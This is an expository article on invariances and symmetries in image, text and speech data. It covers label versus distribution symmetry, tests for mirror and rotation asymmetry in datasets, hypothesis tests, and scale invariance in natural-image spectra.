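# Invariances in natural image, text and speech data, and how to identify them

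## What it means for data to have an invariance

In machine learning, a dataset has an invariance when some change to its examples preserves what matters for the task. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when flipped left to right, and a recorded sentence contains the same words when played at a slightly higher pitch. Engineers use invariances to train models on fewer examples, since a model that already treats a photograph and its mirror image alike does not have to learn about each separately. Assuming an invariance that does not hold lowers accuracy, because the model then ignores a difference that the task depends on.

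*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers have applied the word "invariance" to "a number of related but distinct phenomena". Two of them are properties of data and one is a property of trained models, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

### Three claims under one name

Let x be an example, such as a photograph, and y its label, the answer to be predicted, such as "mug". A transformation g is a rule that turns one example into another. The running example is rotation by a fixed angle, so gx is the rotated photograph. p(x) is the probability that x appears in the data, p(y | x) is the probability of the label y given x, and f(x) is a trained model's output.

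- Label invariance: p(y | gx) = p(y | x). The correct label is the same before and after the rotation.
- Distribution symmetry: p(gx) = p(x). The rotated photograph is exactly as probable in the data as the original.
- Model invariance: f(gx) = f(x). The trained model gives both photographs the same output.

The label of an image can be invariant to rotation even when the distribution of images is not. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts coffee mugs with baseballs. Baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, whereas mugs mostly appear with the handle at the side. An upside-down mug is still a mug, but photographs of one are rare.

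Distribution symmetry does not imply model invariance either. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that rotates portraits by random angles of up to 90 degrees in either direction and uses the angle as the label. If the angles covered a full circle, every orientation would be equally common, but every rotation would still change the correct label. A model that predicts the angle well must therefore change its output when the picture is rotated.

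A model does not become invariant just because the label it learns to predict is invariant. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes an experiment on lists of numbers whose yes-or-no label depended only on the median, the standard deviation and the range, none of which changes when the list is shuffled. After training on 1,000 lists of 32 numbers, an ordinary network got 70.8% right, while a network whose output could not depend on the order got 97.8%. With 100,000 lists, their accuracies rose to 81.0% and 99.3%, but the ordinary network's output still changed with the order.

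Invariance in a model is easy to achieve. A program that labels every image "mug" is invariant to rotation and every other change, regardless of what the images show or how often each occurs. Real classifiers can also be too invariant, though less severely. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies alterations that change an image's true label but not the classifier's answer.

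Much of the theory combines distribution symmetry and label invariance in one definition. Lyle and colleagues call data invariant when p(gx, y) = p(x, y), and *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses the same definition. Since p(x, y) is p(x) multiplied by p(y | x), data must have both properties to satisfy this equation. Lawrence and colleagues observe that theorems on the benefits of invariant models almost always assume x and gx to be equally likely. Such theorems apply to baseballs but don't guarantee a benefit for mugs, because a mug's orientations are not equally likely.

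### Groups, orbits and partial invariance

Rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Two quarter turns make a half turn, a clockwise quarter turn undoes a counterclockwise one, and a turn of zero degrees changes nothing. The orbit of an example is everything the group can turn it into. A photograph's orbit usually has four members under quarter turns and is a continuous loop of images under all rotations. An invariant model gives the same output for every member of an orbit.

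Orbits also give a concrete picture of distribution symmetry. *The geometry of invariant learning* describes sampling from a symmetric distribution as drawing an orbit, then drawing a point on it. For rotations, the second step is picking an angle, with every angle equally likely. A collection of upright photographs lacks this symmetry because its angles are not equally likely.

Some label invariances cannot have a matching symmetry in the input distribution p(x). Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, point out that p(x) can be symmetric only under a compact group, roughly one whose transformations stay within a bounded range, while p(y | x) can also be symmetric under non-compact groups. For example, sliding an object along an infinite line may never change its label, but no probability distribution can give every metre of that line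 the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to one.

Continuous groups can be described compactly by their generators. A generator is an infinitesimal transformation that produces a whole family of transformations when applied repeatedly. For rotation about the centre of an image, the generator moves the point at coordinates (a, b) slightly in the direction (−b, a), at right angles to the line from the centre, and repeating this small movement can produce a rotation by any angle. Benton and colleagues use six generators for flat images: two for shifts, two for stretching, one for rotation and one for shear, which slants the picture.

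Many real invariances hold only over a limited range, such as rotations of up to 45 degrees. The transformations in such a range do not form a group, because two 30-degree turns combine into a 60-degree turn, which is outside the range. Averaging a model's outputs over all rotations of the input makes the average exactly invariant, because turning the input first only reorders the terms. If the average covers only turns from −90 to 90 degrees, the invariance is approximate. For an image already turned by 90 degrees, that average covers turns of 0 to 180 degrees of the original, so the result can differ from the original image's average. Benton and colleagues accept this approximation in return for a method that learns the width of the range from training data.

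Invariance is closely related to equivariance, where the output changes along with the input. For example, if a street photograph is rotated by 10 degrees, the outlines that an equivariant model draws around the cars rotate by 10 degrees too.

The most common way to use a suspected invariance is data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples with their labels unchanged. This assumes that the labels stay correct across the range of transformations the engineer picks. Augmentation does not guarantee an invariant model because, as Lyle and colleagues explain, it minimises the average error over the copies, and a model can have a low average error without giving every copy the same output.

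*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared learned and built-in invariance on handwritten digits rotated by quarter turns. A network trained on augmented data classified 94.0% of the digits correctly, close to the 94.6% of a network whose structure forces invariance. But the augmented network's raw output scores changed when a digit was rotated. Its error on a measure of this change was 98.6, compared with 0 for the structurally invariant network. The augmented network also relied on different parts of the digit at different orientations, and its invariance weakened quickly as the inputs drifted away from the training data.

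### Tasks, labels and the digits 6 and 9

Label invariance is relative to a task, since the task determines the label y. Changing the voice in a recording preserves the label if the task is to recognize the words, but not if it is to identify the speaker. Rotating a portrait preserves the sitter's identity but changes the label in Benton and colleagues' angle task. Distribution symmetry does not depend on the task, because p(gx) = p(x) contains no label.

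Even when the task is fixed, researchers can disagree about whether its labels are invariant. The standard example is digit recognition, where an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Moskalev and colleagues removed the 9s from their data to avoid the problem. Benton and colleagues describe the label of a 6 as "rotationally invariant up until it becomes a '9'", which makes the invariance partial, with a boundary somewhere between upright and upside down. Lawrence and colleagues instead treat 6 and 9 as "distinct digits that simply look similar". On their account, a 6 remains a 6 at every angle, so label invariance is complete, and only the distribution is asymmetric, because people write their 6s upright.

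Whether a 6 keeps its label when turned upside down depends on what the label records. A label for what the writer meant stays the same at every angle, while a label for what a reader would say changes at the angle where readers start to see a 9. We can't choose between these conventions from upright digits, because they include no labelled upside-down 6. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) sort such cases by whether the transformed example occurs in the data and, if so, whether it has the same label. An upside-down 0 occurs with the same label, and they count an upside-down 6 as occurring with a different one. An upside-down 4 matches nothing in the data, so we have to choose its label ourselves.

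When an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9, nothing in a single image can show which digit the writer meant. Wang and colleagues calculated how this limits an invariant classifier's accuracy. The classifier must give every image in an orbit the same label, so at best it picks the most common label there and gets the rest wrong. If all ten digits are equally common and every upside-down 6 is identical to some 9, it gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong, an error of 10%. On printed digits, a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. The invariant network's overall accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the predicted maximum of 90%, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 is not quite a 6. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 94% of the 6s and 95% of the 9s.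 Handwritten 6s and 9s evidently differ enough to be told apart without knowing which way is up. Lawrence and colleagues cite this work in support of their description, but Benton and colleagues' description fits printed digits better.

The choice of convention also affects what counts as an error. Lawrence and colleagues trained a network on upright MNIST digits and found that its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.7% when they rotated the test digits by random quarter turns. They scored it against the original labels, so "9" counted as wrong for an upside-down 6. About one test digit in twenty is an upside-down 6 or 9, so the other convention could change the score by about five points, a small part of the drop. Under the reader's convention, augmenting the training data with digits at every angle gives some copies false labels. The labels stay true under the writer's convention, but the training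 discards orientation, the easiest clue to a digit's identity. Both are reasons to avoid large rotations for a system that will only process upright digits.

### Correlation and intervention

Many of the changes that matter in text and speech are not geometric. The difficulty there is often a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the data although changing that feature alone would not change the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patients' records at several hospitals. One hospital sees more cases of the condition and also begins its notes with its own boilerplate. The classifier learns to predict the condition from the boilerplate, so its accuracy drops at hospitals that were not in the training data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*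 (2022) points out that the term "spurious" is also used for features on which the label does depend, and the label is not invariant to changes in those features.

Ideally, the classifier would be counterfactually invariant to the hospital. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines this property using Z, the feature that should not matter (here the hospital), and X(z), the input that would have existed had Z taken the value z with all else equal. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. Similarly, the label Y is invariant to Z if Y(z) = Y(z′) for every such pair, meaning that each individual example would have had the same label whatever the value of Z.

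Whether Y is invariant to Z depends on what happens to Y when we intervene on Z, which observed frequencies alone cannot establish. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example with two fair coins, Z and U. Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Y is then 1 half the time whatever Z shows, so Z and Y are statistically independent. Yet turning Z over while leaving U alone always changes Y. In a second arrangement, Y copies U and ignores Z, so turning Z over never changes Y. Each of the four combinations of Z and Y still turns up a quarter of the time, so no amount of data on Z and Y could distinguish the two arrangements. Fawkes and Evans show that mixtures of the two also fit the same frequencies. Depending on the mixture, the share of cases in which Y stays the same when Z is turned over can be anything from none to all, and exactly one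 mixture is fully invariant.

A correlation between a feature and a label doesn't show that changing the feature would change the label. In the hospital records, the boilerplate is correlated with the diagnosis, but deleting it would not change the patient's condition. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can predict a label that is invariant to it, and that a label can depend on a word that carries no information about it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject as well as data. Data can still provide evidence against an invariance. Given the right assumptions about what causes what, counterfactual invariance implies that certain quantities are independent, so a clear dependence between them refutes it.

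Rotation is easier to test than a change of hospital in clinical notes, because anyone can rotate an image and ask a person to label it. The note that the same doctor would have written about the same patient at another hospital is not available. An analyst has to construct a substitute by editing the text, or assume enough about how the records came about to do without one.

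## Mirrored photographs and upright digits: testing a dataset for a known symmetry

A computer can mirror a photograph or give a digit a quarter turn exactly, and can do the same to every image in a dataset. This makes distribution symmetry, p(gx) = p(x), testable without any labels. If mirrored photographs were exactly as probable as the originals, no method could tell a pile of one from a pile of the other better than by guessing. Researchers can therefore train a classifier to tell them apart and see how well it does:

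1. Transform part of the dataset and leave the rest alone.
2. Mark each image as "original" or "transformed". The images' own labels play no part.
3. Train a neural network to predict this mark from the image.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out images, which it did not see in training.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy reliably above that is evidence of asymmetry, because the network can only beat guessing if the two piles differ. Accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence of symmetry, since the network may have missed a difference.

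### Mirrored photographs

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied this test to mirror reflection in *Visual Chirality*. An object, such as a left hand, is chiral if it cannot be turned to match its mirror image. A collection of photographs can be symmetric even if the objects in it are chiral. For example, photographs of hands can be symmetric as a collection because left and right hands appear about equally often. Photographs of a symmetric object, however, will be asymmetric as a collection if photographers always stand on the same side of it.

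The main dataset was 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, with 5,000 used for testing. The researchers started with a network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because they hoped it would then rely more on objects and less on pixel-level traces. They trained it further on every photograph in the training set together with its mirror image.

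On photographs resized to 512 by 512 pixels, the network was right 92% of the time, though people often find the task difficult. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced its decisions often highlighted areas near the corners, where file compression leaves traces. When Lin and colleagues instead cut 512-by-512 windows at random positions, accuracy fell to 80%. Many of the most confident decisions relied on writing, so they used a text detector to remove photographs with text and trained the network again, which gave an accuracy of 74%.

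They also tried each network, without further training, on photographs from Flickr, which include landscapes and close-ups as well as people.

| Training photographs | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Resized | 92% | 57% |
| All | Randomly cropped | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Randomly cropped | 74% | 55% |

Some of the drop is expected, because many of the cues involve people and their clothes. But the network that did best on Instagram did slightly worse on Flickr than the one trained on random crops, so much of its lead probably came from traces specific to the Instagram files. The Flickr scores show that only a little of the asymmetry carries over to other photographs.

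To find cues other than text, Lin and colleagues took the network's internal description of the most influential spot in each photograph and grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters. Several clusters were easy to interpret, such as those showing buttoned shirt collars, since shirts usually button on a consistent side, and watches, which people typically wear on the left wrist. Others showed phones and shirt pockets. Guitars also appeared; they are nearly symmetric, but players usually have their left hand on the fretboard. Some clusters centred on sharp edges, which suggests that the network was still using processing traces despite the cropping.

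A separate experiment on 70,000 portraits reached 81% accuracy. Part of this could come from the face-detection software used to select the portraits, which might favour faces turned one way. The same network scored 60% on an independent set of faces, so some of the signal is probably real. In the portraits that Lin and colleagues checked, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked left.

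Hardly any of these cues matter for recognising objects, because a mirrored shirt is still labelled a shirt, just as an upside-down mug is still labelled a mug. Mirroring does matter for a system that has to read signs or work out which wrist a watch is on.

### Asymmetry from cameras and file formats

Some of the asymmetry comes from image processing. Most digital cameras have a grid of colour filters over the sensor, so each pixel records only red, green or blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel, a step called demosaicing. JPEG compression divides the image into square blocks and simplifies each block separately. For the colour information, these blocks cover 16 by 16 pixels.

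Lin and colleagues worked out when such steps can break mirror symmetry. Let T be mirroring and J a processing step. The two commute if their order makes no difference, so that J(Tx) = T(Jx) for every image x. Suppose that every image x is as likely as its mirror image Tx before processing. If J and T commute, processing turns this pair into J(x) and the mirror image of J(x), so the processed images still come in equally likely mirrored pairs. Lin and colleagues also prove the general result that a step that commutes with a transformation preserves any symmetry of the distribution under that transformation. A step that does not commute may break the symmetry, but does not always.

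"Visual Chirality" (Lin et al., 2020) tested whether mirroring commutes with demosaicing and with JPEG compression by applying each pair of operations in both orders to images of random noise and subtracting the results. For demosaicing, the difference was zero only when the image width was odd. The columns of the color filter alternate between green-and-blue and red-and-green, so the grid matches its mirror image only if the first and last columns are of the same kind. For JPEG, the difference was zero only at widths divisible by 16. JPEG starts its blocks at the left edge, so at any other width an incomplete block remains on the right. No odd number is divisible by 16, so the two steps together never commute with mirroring.

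The predictions held for networks trained on noise images that were symmetric before processing. The images were 99, 100 or 112 pixels wide and were processed with demosaicing, JPEG compression or both. The networks did no better than guessing in the two cases that the theory predicted to be symmetric, demosaicing alone at 99 pixels and JPEG alone at 112. In the other seven cases, they were almost always right.

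Random cropping removes the asymmetry caused by demosaicing or JPEG compression alone, because a mirrored filter grid or block grid looks the same as a shifted unmirrored one. It doesn't remove the asymmetry caused by both together. Each JPEG block is an even number of pixels wide, so if the first block of an unmirrored image starts on a green-and-blue column, every block does. In the mirrored image, every block starts on a red-and-green column, and no shift turns one arrangement into the other. On randomly cropped noise images, networks scored 50% after demosaicing or JPEG alone and 100% after both.

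The 80% accuracy on cropped Instagram photographs therefore cannot be credited entirely to collars and watches. The heatmaps show that the network used such objects, but not how accurate it would be without the invisible traces.

### Digits and random quarter turns

Lawrence and colleagues use a version of the test that works for any group whose transformations can be sampled uniformly at random. They split the dataset in half, leave one half alone, and apply a transformation drawn at random from the whole group to each image in the other half. For quarter turns, that means rotating each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. About a quarter of the "transformed" images are therefore unchanged, so even the best possible classifier will misclassify some images.

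The best possible accuracy can be calculated. Suppose that an image has r versions in its orbit, and that a share θᵢ of the originals appear in version i. In the transformed half, every version has the same share, 1/r. When the classifier sees version i, its best guess is whichever half contains more of that version, and it is wrong about the images from the other half. Each half makes up half of the data, so the best accuracy is

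1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ),

where the sum runs over all r versions. If every digit is upright, the shares are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the best accuracy is 1 − ½ × 0.25 = 87.5%. If all four orientations are equally common, it is 50%.

If 70% of the digits in a dataset are upright and 10% are in each of the other three orientations, the best accuracy is 1 − ½ × (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 72.5%. A classifier reaches this by calling upright digits "original" and all others "transformed", which is correct for 70% of the originals and 75% of the transformed digits.

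On MNIST, the classifier scored 86.9%, close to the ceiling of 87.5%, so nearly all the digits have a recognisable upright orientation. When Lawrence and colleagues randomly rotated part of the dataset beforehand, the accuracy fell as the formula predicts.

Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable. Lin and colleagues mirrored every image in the transformed pile, so their ceiling is 100%. In Lawrence and colleagues' version, half of the "transformed" photographs would not be mirrored, because r is 2 for mirroring, so the ceiling is 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 75%. A classifier with accuracy a in Lin and colleagues' version would score a/2 + 1/4 in Lawrence and colleagues' version. The 80% on cropped Instagram photographs corresponds to 65%, and the 92% on resized ones to 71%.

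A low score can also be misleading. Lawrence and colleagues tested points on two interleaved spirals, one always at an upper height and the other at a lower height. The transformation moves a point to the other height, which produces a point that never occurs in the data. The dataset is therefore as asymmetric as possible. A perfect classifier would score 75%, but theirs scored 50%. To notice that a point is at the wrong height, a classifier has to work out which spiral the point belongs to, which is hard to learn from 1,000 points.

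### When orientation helps to predict the label

An asymmetric distribution need not be a reason to avoid data augmentation. If the usual orientation of an image is unrelated to its label, discarding it may cost nothing. Lawrence and colleagues therefore propose a second, task-dependent measure:

1. A small network with random, untrained weights assigns an orientation to each example. Its structure guarantees that when the example turns, the assigned orientation turns with it.
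2. A second network learns to predict the label from this orientation alone.
3. The researchers repeat the procedure after rotating every example at random, which removes any information in the original orientation.
4. They divide the prediction error after random rotation by the error before it. (For accuracies, they divide the other way round.) A ratio well above 1 means that orientation helps to predict the label.

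On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of objects in 40 categories, orientation alone predicted the category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of small molecules in the QM9 dataset, the ratios were only 1.02 to 1.05. The measure worked poorly on MNIST, probably in part because there are only four orientations, so predictions based on orientation alone can include at most four of the ten digits.

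Augmentation can do harm even when the labels are invariant. For example, a model might predict the weight of objects that always stand upright, where weight depends only on volume. Rotating an object changes its height but not its volume. Height is a useful clue to volume, and so to weight, when the objects are upright, but training on copies rotated in every direction destroys that clue.

Lawrence and colleagues analyse this trade-off in linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of d features plus noise with variance σ². Only the d₀ features that the transformation leaves unchanged affect the label. Augmenting with every possible transformation here gives the same result as deleting the other features. The effect depends on how d and d₀ compare with the number of training examples, n.

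Augmentation always helps when there are fewer features than examples (d < n − 1) and no penalty on large weights, even if the distribution is asymmetric. It leaves fewer weights to estimate and removes only features the model doesn't need. The expected error is σ²d/(n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with it, where d₀ is the number of unchanged features. With 100 examples and 50 features, 10 of them unchanged, augmentation reduces the expected error from about 1.02σ² to 0.11σ².

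Averaging an ordinary model's predictions over transformed inputs is riskier. The model may have assigned some of volume's weight to height, and averaging removes height's contribution without restoring volume's. The error can grow without limit as the correlation between the two kinds of features increases.

With more features than examples, augmentation can hurt. Lawrence and colleagues prove that it gives a larger error in a simplified model under these conditions:

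- The unchanged features alone outnumber the examples.
- Unchanged and changing features are strongly correlated, and almost all the variation in the data lies in these correlations.
- The number of independent correlated patterns is smaller than the number of examples.
- The penalty on large weights is close to zero, and the numbers of features and examples are both large.

In their simulation, augmentation raised the error when the correlations were strong. The simulation used 100 examples, 500 features, 200 unchanged features and 50 correlated patterns. For these proportions, their formulas give a limiting error of 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it. A model with this many features fits the noise in every training example exactly. That noise adds less error when it is spread over many unimportant features, and augmentation leaves fewer of them.

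Augmentation can do harm even when the distribution is fully symmetric. If the features are also uncorrelated, the error of the augmented model grows without limit as the number of unchanged features falls toward the number of examples. These results are for linear models with normally distributed features, so they show that augmentation can hurt but do not predict when it will hurt a deep network.

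The experiments with neural networks also gave mixed results. Augmentation with quarter turns lowered accuracy on upright test digits from 98.8% to 97.6%, and augmentation with rotations lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 from 78.1% to 62.0%. On QM9, augmentation helped with most properties or did little harm, although the classifier could tell original molecules from rotated ones 98.3% of the time. Small fragments of the molecules were much closer to symmetric, with a classifier accuracy of 65.9%, and Lawrence and colleagues suggest that augmentation may help a network recognise these fragments at any angle.

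The classifier can also guide augmentation. In a trial on 1,000 MNIST digits, the researchers added only the rotated copies that the classifier gave at least a 45% chance of being original. The resulting accuracy was close to that of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better. This held when all the digits were upright, when all were randomly rotated, and when only the 3s, 4s and 5s were rotated.

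### Kernel and randomization tests

A classifier's accuracy measures the size of an asymmetry but gives no rule for deciding whether chance could explain it. A hypothesis test provides one by assuming that the symmetry holds and limiting how often a researcher will reject a true symmetry, typically to 5%.

*Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) develops such tests of p(gx) = p(x) for a group specified in advance. The tests use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are, to compute a distance between two datasets called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity within one dataset, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. With a suitable kernel, this distance is zero only if both datasets come from the same distribution.

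The researcher uses randomization to decide whether to reject symmetry. They compute a test statistic on the data, such as the distance from a randomly transformed copy, then transform every example at random and recompute the statistic, doing this B times in total. If the distribution is symmetric, the real data are statistically like another randomly transformed version, so their statistic should not stand out. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B), where k is the number of randomized versions whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. If none of 99 randomized versions reaches the real value, the p-value is 0.01. The limit on false rejections is exact for any number of examples and randomized versions, and Chiu and colleagues later proved that it also holds for continuous groups such as all rotations.

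The choice of kernel affects what the test can detect. Lawrence and colleagues compared three kernels with their classifier on molecules, using the same kind of randomization to obtain p-values from the classifier's accuracy. Two kernels based on distances between nearby atoms gave results similar to the classifier's, but the third, which compared only averages and spreads, gave less sensible results. The classifier needs no kernel because it learns what to compare, although someone still has to choose the network.

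Rejecting p(gx) = p(x) does not show whether g changes the labels, and a small p-value does not mean that the asymmetry is large. Given enough photographs and a sensitive enough statistic, the traces of demosaicing and JPEG compression would lead to rejection on their own. If the test does not reject, the distribution may be symmetric, or the sample may be too small or the kernel unsuitable.

In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026) instead use kernels to test whether two datasets differ, ignoring a specified transformation. For example, two sets of heart-sound recordings should not count as different just because the recordings start at different moments.

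Label invariance, p(y | gx) = p(y | x), needs a separate test unless p(x) is already known to be symmetric. Chiu and colleagues show that it holds exactly when an example's position in its orbit gives no further information about the label once we know the orbit. If the label is the angle of a rotated portrait, the position determines the label, so the invariance fails.

General-purpose tests for statements of this form exist, but any that limits false rejections in every possible case has no power to detect a violation. Chiu and colleagues therefore use a test that relies on more of the problem's structure. It keeps each example's orbit and label and draws a new position from the distribution of positions for that orbit. If the label is invariant, the redrawn examples follow the same distribution as the real ones, so a p-value can be computed as before. In practice, the distribution of positions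 usually has to be estimated from examples with similar orbits, so the limit on false rejections is only approximate in small samples. The test can also check a trained model if the model's outputs replace the labels, and Chiu and colleagues use it this way on a digit classifier trained with augmentation.

This test can reject label invariance even when p(x) is asymmetric, but only if examples from similar orbits occur in different positions. If every 4 in a dataset is upright and no other digit looks like a rotated 4, the test has nothing to compare the 4s with and cannot reject their label invariance, even if it is false.

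## Scale in photographs and dates in text: symmetries in unlabelled statistics

A computer can mirror a photograph exactly, but it cannot turn it into one taken from twice as far away, because the more distant view includes surroundings outside the original frame. To look for symmetry under changes of scale, researchers therefore measure a simple statistic over many unlabelled photographs and check whether it depends on the scale. Counts of word pairs in unlabelled text have revealed a comparable symmetry.

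### Equal contrast at every scale

Any greyscale photograph is a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency, f, is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of viewing angle. Low frequencies make up broad areas such as sky and ground, and high frequencies make up fine detail such as twigs. The power spectrum is the squared strength of the waves at each frequency.

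Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the spectra of six photographs, taken in England and Greece, of scenes without buildings or roads. In all six, power fell roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cut the power to about a quarter. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traces the first report of such a power law to a 1957 paper on television signals.

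A 1/f² spectrum means that a photograph has equal contrast energy at every scale. Each wave has a direction as well as a frequency, so we can plot it as a point on a plane, at distance f from the centre. The waves with frequencies between f and 2f, a range called an octave, then fill a ring. At distance u from the centre, the power is k/u² for some constant k and the circumference is 2πu, so the total power in the ring is

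∫ (k/u²) · 2πu du, from u = f to u = 2f, which equals 2πk ln 2.

The result does not depend on f, because the next ring out has four times the area but the power at corresponding points is a quarter as large.

Stepping back to twice the distance halves the apparent size of everything and doubles every frequency. The power in each ring moves to the next ring out, but the spectrum stays the same because all the rings hold the same power. Field starts instead by requiring the power between f and nf to be the same for every f, and derives the law from that. The law can hold only over a limited range of frequencies, because infinitely many rings of equal power would add up to infinite power.

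Field expected 1/f² to be a rough average and named a field of grass and the night sky as likely exceptions. Later measurements support the average but also show exceptions. Ruderman and the physicist William Bialek photographed woodland in New Jersey with two lenses so that they could follow the power law over a frequency range of nearly 300 to 1. The exponent was 1.81 in the woods but about 2.3 for photographs of beaches. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 for fifteen patches of a savanna photograph from Botswana, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports about 2 for patches from the van Hateren collection of natural photographs. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found a much steeper fall with frequency in STL-10, a machine-learning dataset of small photographs of varied subjects.

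If power falls as 1/f^γ, each octave holds 2^(2−γ) times as much power as the octave below it:

| Photographs | Exponent γ | Power in each octave relative to the octave below |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey woods | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| Botswana savanna | 2.0 ± 0.1 | about 1 |
| Van Hateren collection | about 2 | about 1 |
| Beaches | about 2.3 | about 0.8 |
| STL-10 | about 3 | about 0.5 |

The STL-10 photographs were only 96 pixels wide, and blur may account for some of the difference, since it removes fine detail.

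Images with an exponent other than 2 can still be scale-invariant in Ruderman's wider sense, which allows the contrast to be multiplied by a constant after each change of scale. In the woods, stepping back to twice the distance would reduce the power at every frequency by about 12%, and raising the contrast by 7% would restore it. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) compares this to physical systems at a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. These systems are scale-invariant, but their exponents can also differ from the simplest prediction. Strictly, the woodland photographs are symmetric under a change of scale combined with a change of contrast.

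### Statistics beyond pairs of pixels

The power spectrum depends only on how the brightness of pairs of pixels varies together. Symmetry of the whole distribution is a much stronger property, because it covers every feature of the images. *Pattern theory* states the hypothesis that natural images, treated as infinite in extent, come from a probability distribution that stays the same when the images are shifted or rescaled. A distribution over infinite patterns can be symmetric under shifts, as it is for an endless row of fair coin flips, but a distribution over the position of a single object on an infinite line cannot.

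Ruderman tested this hypothesis further by averaging the woodland photographs over blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and plotting how often each level of contrast occurred at each size. The six curves lay on top of one another once they were rescaled to the same width. Very dark and very bright blocks remained much more common than in a bell curve, although averaging about a thousand independent pixels would have produced one. The sizes of brightness changes between neighbouring blocks gave the same result. This is stronger evidence than the spectrum, because the shape of these curves depends on many pixels at once.

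Not every statistic behaved this way. The correlation between two pixels followed a power law up to a distance of about 20 pixels and fell exponentially beyond that. The contrast curves also narrowed about twice as fast as Ruderman had expected from the spectrum as block size grew. Ruderman suggests that the scaling may be imperfect and may differ between directions.

Power also depends on direction. The exponents above come from spectra averaged over all directions, but before averaging, the woodland spectrum had extra power along the horizontal and vertical. Randono found a similar cross in the spectra of STL-10 and attributes it to three causes. Some photographs have bars along their edges from cropping, and many contain horizons, tree trunks and walls. The main cause is the method of calculation, which treats a photograph as one tile in a repeating pattern, so any mismatch between opposite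 edges acts like a sharp line. The cross is therefore a poor measure of how much the scenes themselves favour some directions. Randono left it out of the fit.

Even a perfect power-law spectrum would leave out most of what people see in a photograph. Randono constructs random noise with this kind of spectrum, and the noise contains no objects. The savanna patches in *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* had nearly the same spectrum although they showed different things. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that telling cats from dogs requires correlations among more than two pixels.

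### Edges and object sizes

Researchers have disagreed about the origin of the power law. Some attribute it to the sharp edges in photographs, because the spectrum of a single boundary between light and dark falls as 1/f². Others attribute it to objects coming in all sizes. Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, recount how Ruderman developed the second explanation with a "dead leaves" model, in which circles of random brightness land on a surface one after another and cover those beneath.

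In this model, two pixels tend to match when the same circle covers both. Only circles wider than q can cover two pixels a distance q apart. The chance that a circle of diameter s covers both is proportional to s² times a function g of the ratio q/s. If the share of circles with diameter s falls as s^−(3+η), the total chance is proportional to

∫ s² g(q/s) s^−(3+η) ds, from s = q upwards.

Substituting s = qu reduces the integral to q^−η times a constant. The correlation between pixels therefore falls as q^−η, which corresponds to a spectrum of 1/f^(2−η). With η = 0.2, the exponent is 1.8, close to that for the photographs of the New Jersey woods. If all the circles have the same diameter, the correlation is instead zero at distances greater than that diameter, so the images have a typical scale.

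Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001), in *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images*, defended the first explanation. They calculated that the spectrum of a uniform region is flat at frequencies too low to resolve it and falls as 1/f³ at frequencies far above the inverse of its size. The spectrum of an image made of overlapping regions has a slope that is a weighted average of these. Balboa and colleagues therefore found it unsurprising that measured exponents lie between 1.5 and 3 and average about 2, whatever the exact distribution of region sizes.

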